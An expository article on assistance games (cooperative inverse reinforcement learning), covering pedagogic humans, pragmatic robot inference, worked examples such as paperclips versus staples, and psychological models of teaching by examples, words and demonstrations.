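# Human Teaching and Pragmatic Robot Inference in Assistance Games

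## What is an assistance game, and what does teaching mean in one?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another whose goal it does not know. A human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to work out what she wants from what she does while helping her get it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study value alignment, the problem of building machines that pursue what people want.

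In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the assistance game in the form that later work builds on. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique that infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for that reward. They saw two faults in using IRL alone for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward it infers will end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is. The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows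 the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do with a pot that has sat too long on the hot plate.

In 2014, Fern and colleagues studied an assistant that must guess a hidden goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later modeled the human as a player who makes her own choices, which they considered crucial because it lets the model represent her incentive to teach. Recent papers mostly call this model an "assistance game".

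### The rules

The formal definition has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, with a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that turns a state and a pair of actions into a number once θ has a value;
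- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state together with each θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value).

The parameter θ can stand for almost anything a person might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. In this game, θ is the house the human wants to build, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A block scores +1 if it brings the building closer to that house and −1 if it is wrong, whichever player places it.

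The game begins by drawing s₀ and θ at random from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's action and receive the same reward, and then the state changes. The order of moves varies between papers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action first, on the ground that people can usually predict a robot's action from its beginning. Both papers assume that both players can see the state of the world, an assumption that *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops.

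A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ. The robot's policy πᴿ can depend only on the states and actions so far, and since past rewards are not on that list, the robot cannot simply read θ off its score. A pair of policies has the expected value

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

the average, over everything chance may do, of the discounted rewards added up. An optimal pair makes J as large as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are careful about what this means: it is the best the two can do if they can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. A real person and a real robot rarely get that meeting.

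The game also has a one-round form. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies many repetitions of it, with a θ that may change between rounds. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). A human policy is then a table from goals to actions, and an assistant policy is a table from her actions to its own. With two goals and two actions on each side, each player has four possible tables, which makes sixteen pairs. Even this small game is difficult because the human's action both earns reward and is the assistant's only evidence about θ, and the action that earns the most reward may not be the most informative.

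### Belief, and the model of the human behind it

The robot's belief b(θ) is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ. It starts at the prior, and each human action changes it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) b(θ′),

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′. In words: take each candidate goal, multiply its old probability by the probability that a human with that goal would have acted this way, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the belief is all the robot needs to carry forward. Some optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through the current state and the robot's belief.

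Bayes' rule needs the term πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), a model of how the human behaves under each goal. The robot cannot observe this directly, as it does an action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the change in belief therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if her goal had been different. Two robots with the same prior can watch the same action and reach different beliefs because they assume different policies.

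The usual model of a person who pursues a goal with some mistakes is Boltzmann-rational choice, a standard rule in psychology and economics:

πᴴ(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of an action, the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and acts well afterwards, and ∝ means "in proportion to". β sets how reliably she picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, she chooses between them at random when β = 0, takes the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1, and takes it more than 99% of the time when β = 5. In the limit as β grows, she always takes a best action, choosing evenly among any that tie. Some papers divide the value by a parameter instead. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) divides it by λ, so a small λ means few mistakes.

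### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. IRL can be part of a best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a game in which the human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. If the human demonstrates as an expert would with nobody watching, the robot's best response is to run IRL on the demonstration and then act optimally for the average θ under the resulting belief.

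When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry puts it, no player could improve her payoff by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Since human and robot share one payoff, an optimal pair is always an equilibrium, because if one player changes policy, the result is another pair scored by the same J, and no pair scores higher than the optimal one. But an equilibrium may not be optimal, even when the players' interests are identical. In the encyclopedia's example, two players each pick one of two options. Both get 10 if they both pick the first, 1 if they both pick the second, and nothing if their picks differ. Agreeing on the second option is also an equilibrium, because whoever switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

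### Teaching, and four characters

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the definition of an assistance game includes no bonus for guessing θ correctly and no rule that the human must explain herself. Teaching here means choosing an action partly for what the robot will infer from it, and it need not involve words. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cook who washes her hands after touching raw chicken even when she is alone, but who makes sure a novice sees her do it if one is beside her.

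The value of a lesson depends on the payoff. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes two versions of learning from a demonstration. In the first, which is an assistance game, the robot then acts and both players receive the reward it collects, so a better belief has value only if it leads the robot to act better. In the second, the robot only reports its estimate of the reward function, and the payoff is the accuracy of that estimate. This version belongs to cooperative inference, which studies a teacher who chooses data and a learner who draws conclusions from them, each defined in terms of the other. Much work on teaching uses the second payoff because it is simpler, but the results apply to assistance games only to the extent that accurate robots are also helpful.

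Four characters recur throughout this literature, two humans and two robots:

- The literal human pursues her goal as if no robot were learning from her.
- The literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal, as standard IRL does.
- The pedagogic human chooses her actions partly for what the robot, which she takes to be literal, will infer from them.
- The pragmatic robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

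The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener interprets a remark by considering why the speaker chose it. Fisac and colleagues apply this idea to actions. The sequence of humans and robots could continue with a human who teaches the pragmatic robot, and so on. When the human's teaching and the robot's interpretation of it each fit the other, the pair is in a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

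Definitions of the literal human differ slightly in what she assumes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute her values as if she were working alone, and call her solipsistic. The literal robot of Fisac and colleagues instead assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew her goal. Under both definitions, she is literal because she chooses actions without considering their effect on the robot's belief.

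The labels differ between papers. Milli and Dragan call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic". They twice describe it as assuming a literal human, but this is a mistake, since the equations that follow use the pedagogic human. They also number levels separately for each player, so the four characters, in the order above, are H0, R0, H1 and R1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number both players in a single sequence, H0, R1, H2, R3. "R1" is therefore the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's paper and the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's.

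### A path across the grass

Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference between the characters with a small problem. A person walks to a goal while a robot watches. One route crosses a lawn and the other keeps to the pavement, and the two are otherwise equally good. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed but has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too, so θ has just two values.

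A literal human who may use the grass has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. One who may not use it always takes the pavement. Her policy fits in a table:

| | takes the grass | takes the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| grass allowed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot applies Bayes' rule with the right-hand column. "Forbidden" gets weight 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and "allowed" gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The weights add to 3/4, so the robot's belief that the grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If she had crossed the lawn, the robot would have been certain that the grass is allowed, because a human for whom it is forbidden never crosses it.

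The 0 and the 1 in the bottom row hold only for a human who makes no mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational human would sometimes stray onto forbidden grass, so her choosing the pavement would be weaker evidence that the grass is forbidden. If the penalty for straying, multiplied by β, equals 1, she keeps to the pavement about 73% of the time when the grass is forbidden, and after one such walk the robot's belief that it is forbidden is only 0.59. A more reliable human raises this belief toward 2/3 but never past it, because a human who is free to use the grass may also choose the pavement.

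Repeated walks on the pavement slowly make the robot more confident that the grass is forbidden. If she chooses afresh each time, every further walk doubles the odds of a ban, so the probability the robot assigns to a ban rises to 4/5 after two walks and 8/9 after three. A robot that initially gave a ban a one-in-ten chance would need four walks to think it more likely than not. A pedagogic human who is allowed to use the grass would spare the robot this uncertainty by crossing the lawn every time.

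## Why would a person who knows the goal teach instead of simply pursuing it?

The walker who crosses the lawn to show that it is open gives up nothing, because both routes suit her equally well. But teaching usually takes time or uses up an action that could have earned more reward, so a human who cares only about the shared reward needs a reason to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game small enough to solve by hand to show that teaching can be worthwhile because it improves what the robot does afterwards.

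### The robot acts on an average

In what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an apprenticeship game, the human first demonstrates a task, taking turns with the robot, and the robot then works alone. Once alone, the robot can't learn more about θ, even by exploring, because the human has stopped acting and the robot does not see its score. It should therefore choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its current belief. Their Theorem 2 shows that this is the policy that would be best if θ were certain to equal its mean. This holds when the reward is a weighted sum with θ as the weights, because the average reward over all candidate values of θ then equals the reward at the average θ. For example, a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1/3 acts as if θ were 1/6. If θ enters the reward in some other way, the robot has to average the reward functions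 themselves.

So the robot acts on a single number, and humans who want quite different things can leave it with the same one.

### Paperclips and staples

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human needs office supplies. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. Only paperclips count at θ = 1, only staples count at θ = 0, and both are worth the same at θ = 0.5. Every value of θ is equally likely at the start.

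The human moves first and makes two items. Her options are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The robot then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), so it produces 100 items if it makes both kinds and 90 if it makes only one. The game then ends, and both players receive the reward for the whole pile.

Suppose the human acts as IRL assumes an expert does, taking the action with the highest immediate reward and ignoring its effect on the robot's belief. Below θ = 0.5 she makes two staples, and above it she makes two paperclips. At exactly 0.5 all three options give a reward of 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

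A robot that expects this expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5, the mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. The mixed batch is then worth 50 and a batch of only one kind is worth 45, so it makes the mixed batch.

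Now take a human with θ = 0.49. She likes staples very slightly more than paperclips, and she would much rather have 100 mixed items than 90 staples. But if she makes two staples, as an expert would, the robot cannot tell her from someone who has no use for paperclips at all. Making one of each gets her the batch she wants:

| Human makes | Worth of her items | Worth of the robot's batch | Total |
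|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 × 0.51 = 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She sacrifices 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

For any θ, given how this robot responds, the human is choosing between 92 staples (worth 92(1 − θ)), 51 of each (worth 51), and 92 paperclips (worth 92θ). Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both other values. The condition 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51 gives θ ≥ 41/92, and 92θ ≤ 51 gives θ ≤ 51/92. She therefore makes one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5. Outside that range she acts as the expert does. At θ = 0.1, for example, making two staples already leads the robot to make the 90 staples she wants.

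This example proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 3: in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert is to stop acting like one. The robot's replies remain best after she changes her policy, so the two have moved from a pair of policies that was not an equilibrium to one that is. This is a problem for anyone who builds such a robot, because assuming expert behaviour gives the user a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that false assumptions about users are a notorious source of software faults.

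The theorem only claims that such games exist, and in this one the average gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of θ, an expert and a robot that expects an expert earn 69. A human who teaches raises this by 25/92, to about 69.27. That is 98% of the possible improvement, since a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to about 69.28. The average gain is small because an expert's demonstration already serves most humans well. It is concentrated among humans whose θ is near the middle of its range, where it reaches 5 units on a total of 46.

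Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), restates the theorem for a Boltzmann-rational human, though the proof still uses an expert who never errs. The error-free version is more informative. A human who sometimes picks the worse action by accident never plays an exact best response anyway, so we can learn little about teaching from the fact that she departs from it.

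### Teaching pays only if the robot can use the lesson

How far the human departs from expert behaviour depends on what the robot can do with the information. Let the robot make m of each item or M of one. For a human with θ below 0.5, making one of each instead of two staples costs 1 − 2θ on her own turn. It changes the worth of the robot's batch from M(1 − θ) to m. She teaches when the gain, m − M(1 − θ), is at least as large as the cost. Solving for θ, and doing the same for a human above 0.5, gives an upper threshold of

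(1 + m) / (2 + M)

and a lower threshold of 1 minus that. With m = 50 and M = 90 the upper threshold is 51/92, as before. The formula holds as long as 2m is at least M, so that the robot has some use for the mixed batch. Keeping the ratio of 5 to 9 and changing only the scale gives these ranges:

| Robot makes | Human makes one of each when θ is | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | exactly 0.5 | 0 |
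| 5 of each, or 9 of one | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 50 of each, or 90 of one | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.109 |
| 500 of each, or 900 of one | 0.445 to 0.555 | 0.111 |

When the robot produces nothing, the range of θ in which the human teaches shrinks to a point, and she acts as an expert again. As the robot's output grows, her sacrifice matters less and the range approaches 4/9 to 5/9. A robot that knew θ would choose the mixed batch within those limits, so she ends up teaching whenever teaching would change what the robot does.

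Scale alone is not enough, however. If 2m = M, as when the robot can make 45 of each or 90 of one, the range is a single point at any scale. Mixing then produces no extra items, so the robot only needs to know whether θ is above or below 0.5, and an ordinary expert demonstration shows this without the person giving up any reward.

### Finding a good demonstration

With three actions on each side, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find the optimal pair by checking every possibility. This is impractical in larger games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a one-round game in which just ten goals and ten actions for each player give 10²⁰ pairs of policies. They proved that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different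 are the same.

The human's task is easier if the robot's policy stays fixed. In a single round, she can then compare her actions one by one. Over a long demonstration, her task is still hard because she has to choose a whole path, and each path leads the robot to a different belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the full game to a planning problem for one decision-maker, but that problem is also hard to solve, so they devised a shortcut.

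The shortcut applies when the reward is linear in a set of features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as how close it is to some landmark. Write φ(τ) for the totals of the features along a path τ. The reward of the path is then φ(τ)ᵀθ, each total multiplied by its weight in θ and added up. Two policies with the same average totals earn the same reward whatever θ is, so a robot that expects an expert can do well by matching the totals it saw in the demonstration. The human can exploit this. She works out φ_θ, the totals that the robot would expect on average from people with her goal, and chooses the path that maximises

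φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she collects while demonstrating, and the second is a penalty for totals that would mislead the robot. The number η sets how much weight she gives the penalty.

Suppose a grid has two landmarks with weights 1 and 0.8, and the features count the steps she spends at each. An expert stays at the first landmark for all ten steps, which gives totals of (10, 0) and a reward of 10. If people with this goal average (6, 4), her squared mismatch is 4² + 4² = 32. She could instead spend six steps at the first landmark, one moving and three at the second. This path earns 8.4, but its mismatch is 1. With η = 0.1, the expert's path scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 and the second path scores 8.4 − 0.1 = 8.3, so the rule picks the second path. With η = 0, it picks the expert's path.

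This rule only approximates a best response. The right penalty would be the reward the robot later loses because of its mistaken belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the squared distance instead because that loss takes a lot of computation to calculate.

### The navigation experiment

They tested the rule in simulation on a two-dimensional grid. In the first half of each game, the human steers a robot from the middle of the map, and the robot learns from the human's path. It uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes people choose whole paths with Boltzmann-rational noise. In the second half the robot steers itself, and Hadfield-Menell adds that it starts from a random position. The features measure closeness to 3 or 10 points that both players know. For each number of features, they drew 500 values of θ, with every weight between −1 and 1, and ran each value with both a simulated expert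 and a simulated instructive human who follows the rule above.

The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. The second was the KL divergence between the paths that the inferred and true rewards would produce, which is zero when the paths agree. The third was the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards. Lower is better for all three.

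| | Regret | KL divergence | Reward distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 features, instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 features, expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 features, instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the expert walks straight to the spot with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. A human who is teaching visits both high-reward areas, because knowing about both helps a robot that may start anywhere on the map.

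The instructive human did better on every measure, and with 500 sampled rewards the differences are far too large to be chance. With three features she nearly eliminated the robot's regret. With ten she cut it by 73%, although the robot's estimate of the reward hardly improved, from a distance of 15.3 to 13.3. The robot learned enough to act well without learning the reward function accurately, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure of how much the teaching helped. The absolute gap in regret between the two humans is about the same for both feature counts (11.1 and 11.8), and the gaps in the other two measures are much larger with three features. These results fit the later reading in the dissertation, that three features make an easier teaching problem, better than the claim Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make at one point, that the gap is especially large with ten.

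The experiment probably overstates the benefit of teaching somewhat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure regret only for the robot's policy, so their table leaves out the reward that the instructive human gives up while demonstrating. She also knows exactly which algorithm the robot runs, and the researchers tuned η before the games began. Both humans were programs, so the results measure how much a person could gain from teaching but give no evidence that people do teach.

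### How much noise the robot should expect

The instructive human's success also depends on β, which represents how reliable the robot assumes she is. Hadfield-Menell plots regret against β and finds that regret is lowest at an intermediate value. At β = 0, the robot expects random behaviour and learns nothing from any demonstration. At very high β, it expects every human to follow the best path for her goal. Many goals share the same best path, so she has no way to show which one is hers.

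In the paperclip game, suppose a human with θ = 0.1 wants the robot to distinguish her from one with θ = 0.4. Making two staples is the strongest evidence she can offer. If the robot expects Boltzmann-rational choices based on immediate reward, that action is equally likely from both humans at β = 0, 1.5 times as likely from her at β = 1, and 1.7 times as likely at β = 2. By β = 20 the ratio falls to 1.02, because the robot expects both humans to make two staples nearly every time. Moderate noise in the model lets the robot infer how strong a preference is from an action, since a human with a mild preference would sometimes have done something else.

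Hadfield-Menell studies how noisy the human should be in a game where she repeatedly tells the robot which action she prefers and the robot may choose a different one. A careful human reveals θ quickly but leaves the robot little to improve on. If she is careless, the robot learns more slowly but eventually does much better than she could alone. That advantage is large partly because she does badly by herself, so it isn't a reason to be careless. Hadfield-Menell also points out that being more reliable takes attention and effort.

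Effort matters for demonstrations too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in the way that makes the robot learn fastest, even if they give up some reward to do so. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, raises a doubt about this for more complicated robots. A person may find it easier to do the task nearly as well as she can than to teach it optimally, because teaching requires her to think about how the robot learns as well as the task. The reward function in these games does not count the effort of thinking. In the paperclip game, teaching is worth 0.27 units on average out of 69, so even a small penalty for that effort would make it rational for her to skip the calculation and just make the staples.

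## How do models of human teaching describe the choice of evidence?

The instructive human in the navigation experiment was a program that followed a rule its designers had written. Psychologists instead asked people to teach, recorded the evidence they chose, and looked for a rule that would produce the same choices.

### Choosing examples

Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed such a rule in 2008, and Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, developed and tested it. A teacher knows which hypothesis h is true and chooses data d to show a learner. Two equations describe the pair:

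P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Under the first equation, the teacher favours data that would leave the learner with a high belief in the truth, and the exponent α sets how strongly. At α = 0, she picks at random among the data that fit the truth. At α = 1, which Shafto and colleagues use throughout, she is twice as likely to pick an example that leaves the learner 80% sure of the truth as one that leaves him 40% sure. At α = 2, she is four times as likely. As α grows without limit, she always picks the best example. Shafto and colleagues prefer a finite α because a teacher may be wrong about what her learner already assumes. In the second equation, the learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose the data as the likelihood.

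The teacher's equation and the learner's equation each depend on the other's solution. Shafto and colleagues solve them by starting with a learner who assumes the examples are chosen at random. They work out the teacher's best reply, then the learner's, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Their worked example shows the effect of the first round. A line has three cells, and the concept is an unbroken run of one or more of them, which gives six possibilities. The teacher picks two cells, and the learner hears whether each lies in the run. Suppose the run is the whole line:

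| Cells the teacher picks | Runs that fit | Literal learner's belief in the whole line | Teacher picks this with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | cells 1–2, whole line | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 | whole line | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | cells 2–3, whole line | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A random teacher would pick each pair a third of the time. Suppose a learner who knows that the teacher is helpful hears that cells 1 and 2 are both in the run. A teacher who means only cells 1 and 2 has three possible lessons. Each would lead a literal learner to give the short run a probability of 1/2, so she picks this one with probability 1/3. A teacher who means the whole line picks it with probability 1/4. The learner's belief in the short run is therefore (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, or 57%, compared with 50% for a literal learner. His belief is higher because a teacher who meant the whole line would probably have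 marked its ends.

### The rectangle game

In the two-dimensional version, the concept is a rectangle hidden on a board, and the teacher marks points that the learner sees labelled as inside or outside it. The learner needs six points to be certain of the rectangle, two inside and four outside. The model predicts that two points are enough for a good guess if the teacher puts them in opposite corners, or puts one of them just outside the edge.

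Shafto and colleagues had 18 students act as teachers. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle fell in its corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Of the points they placed outside, 97% fell in the band nearest the boundary, 3% in the middle band and none in the farthest. The students had no partner in the room and knew only that their examples were for teaching.

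The experiment's evidence about learners is less clear. People who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, and people in a comparison group did not. But the comparison group picked their own points, so the groups differed in what they saw as well as in what they believed about it.

A second experiment separates the two. Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three cards, each with a line on it, as examples of a made-up object called a widget, and then asked whether lines of other lengths could be widgets too. Earlier participants had chosen some of the sets for teaching, and the rest were random. For each kind of set, some people were told that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards had been picked at random. People who were told about a teacher accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of set they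 saw. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them.

Learners also seem to need practice to treat evidence as deliberately chosen. Across the rectangle game and a third experiment on cause and effect, learners who had first acted as teachers showed all seven effects that the model predicts, while those who had not taught showed only four. When a lesson consisted of one point inside the rectangle and one outside, the learners who had not taught did the opposite of what the model predicts. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples go with which concept, so they can skip reasoning about what the other person is thinking. A robot's user has usually never been in the robot's position.

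The best example also depends on how well the learner can tell neighbouring items apart. If they are hard to distinguish, the learner may perceive a point near the boundary as being on the wrong side. When Shafto and colleagues added this perceptual noise to the model, its best examples moved away from the boundary, roughly to where people in an older study had put them.

### Choosing words

Speakers face the same problem, with words as their evidence. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank) models how they solve it with the rational speech act (RSA) framework. The framework's best-known test is a reference game that Frank and Goodman (2012) ran on the web for *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. A speaker wants to point out one of three objects and may use only one word. In the model, she chooses among the words that are true of the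 object with probability proportional to 1/|w|, where |w| is the number of objects in view that the word fits.

Take a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects and get weight 1/2. "Green" and "circle" each fit one and get weight 1. Rescaling the weights for each object gives the speaker's choices:

| She means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
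|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A listener who hears "blue" and takes it literally gives the two blue objects even odds. A pragmatic listener compares the probabilities in the "blue" column. If he thought all three objects equally likely beforehand, his belief in the blue square is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 60%, because a speaker who meant the circle would more often have said "circle". But if the circle stands out so much that he thought it twice as likely as the square to be the subject, he favors the circle instead, at 57%.

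Frank and Goodman measured those starting odds by asking 276 people which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word. Another 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use, and 263 bet on the object after hearing the word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners', while the starting odds alone correlated at only 0.19 with the listeners'. The 0.99 is weaker evidence of pragmatic listening than it looks, because a literal listener would also bet nothing on an object that the word does not fit. Without the cases where the model predicts a bet of 0 or 100, the correlation falls to 0.87. Where literal and pragmatic listeners would bet differently, as with "blue" above, the gap may be only ten points.

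The speaker and the teacher follow the same rule. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, derive the speaker from Boltzmann-rational choice with the utility

log(literal listener's belief in the right object) − cost of the word.

The exponential of α times a logarithm is a power, so when all words have the same cost this is P_learner^α again, and the literal listener's belief is 1/|w|. Frank and Goodman keep the cost constant and stop the recursion after one speaker and one listener. If costs differ, the speaker can have a reason to say less than she could. The teaching equations can include a cost too. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) gives the teacher a prior over data sets, and a low prior on a data set has the same effect as a high cost.

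### Choosing actions over time

Words have literal meanings from which reasoning about a speaker can start, but actions don't, so a model of teaching by demonstration needs another starting point. Ho and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In their 2016 model, the literal meaning of a path is the belief an IRL observer would form on seeing it. A person showing the task picks whole paths with probability proportional to the αth power of the observer's belief in the true reward function. This is the teacher's equation with paths as the data.

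They tested the model on a grid with three marked squares, one of which was the goal. Some participants had to reach the goal, and others had to show a partner where it was. Two of the goals each had a path that distinguished them early from the other squares, such as going up first and then right. The showing group took such a path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. The group that only had to reach the goal took one 1.05 times. The showing group also swerved on the way to the third goal about three times as often, which the model had not predicted.

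In a second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, each either safe or worth −2 points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it walked over several kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours.

The 2016 model accounts for such loops too easily, because nothing in its formula makes a long path expensive. The task reward affects only the observer's literal reading and a filter that drops paths that are very long or very improbable. In the later version, which Ho and colleagues presented in 2018 and Milli and Dragan write out, the demonstrator earns at each step

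r′ = r + κ [ b′(θ) − b(θ) ].

Here r is the ordinary task reward for the step. The bracket is the change in the literal observer's belief in the true reward function, from b(θ) before the step to b′(θ) after it. The number κ converts belief into points. If κ = 10, a detour that loses 2 points is worth taking when it raises the observer's belief by more than 0.2. The demonstrator plans ahead with r′ in place of r and chooses actions Boltzmann-rationally.

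Without discounting, the changes in belief add up to the last belief minus the first, so her total is the task reward plus κ times the overall gain in belief. Walking in circles gains her nothing unless the observer ends up surer than before. With the tile experiment's eight possible reward functions and equal starting probabilities, a complete lesson can add at most 7κ/8 to her total. Discounting gives more weight to early gains in belief, which favours taking the informative steps first.

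At κ = 0 there is no bonus, so she behaves exactly like the literal human if she is equally noisy. At a very large κ the task reward hardly matters, so she will deliberately cross a dangerous tile if that convinces the observer. She also becomes less random, because the noise stays the same size while the differences in value grow.

The κ model gives less weight than the earlier equations to differences between small beliefs. Under the power rule with α = 1, a path that raises the observer's belief to 10% is ten times as likely as one that leaves it at 1%. Under the κ model, with κ and the noise both set to 1 and equal task rewards, it is only e^0.09 ≈ 1.09 times as likely. So when a learner has nearly ruled out the truth, the power rule strongly favors paths that correct him, while a teacher following the κ rule may leave him there.

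*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) places the model within a general account of two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning aims to change the world, and belief-directed planning aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who ties his daughter's shoes while showing her how is doing both, so he has to predict how each movement will affect her beliefs as well as the laces. This makes his planning problem larger than if he were only tying the shoes, and the researchers kept it manageable in their simulations by using a limited set of beliefs that the observer was likely to reach. An observer who knows that the demonstration is deliberate can use Bayes' rule to infer the goals behind the movements, including the lesson. An observer who is unsure also has to infer whether the demonstration is deliberate. Ho and colleagues allow for this second case in the mathematics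 but concentrate on the first.

### Teaching as the aim, or as a by-product

These models reward the teacher for different things. Shafto and colleagues' equations reward her only for the learner's belief, while the κ model rewards her for both the task and the belief. In an assistance game, she is rewarded only through the shared reward, and teaching is a by-product.

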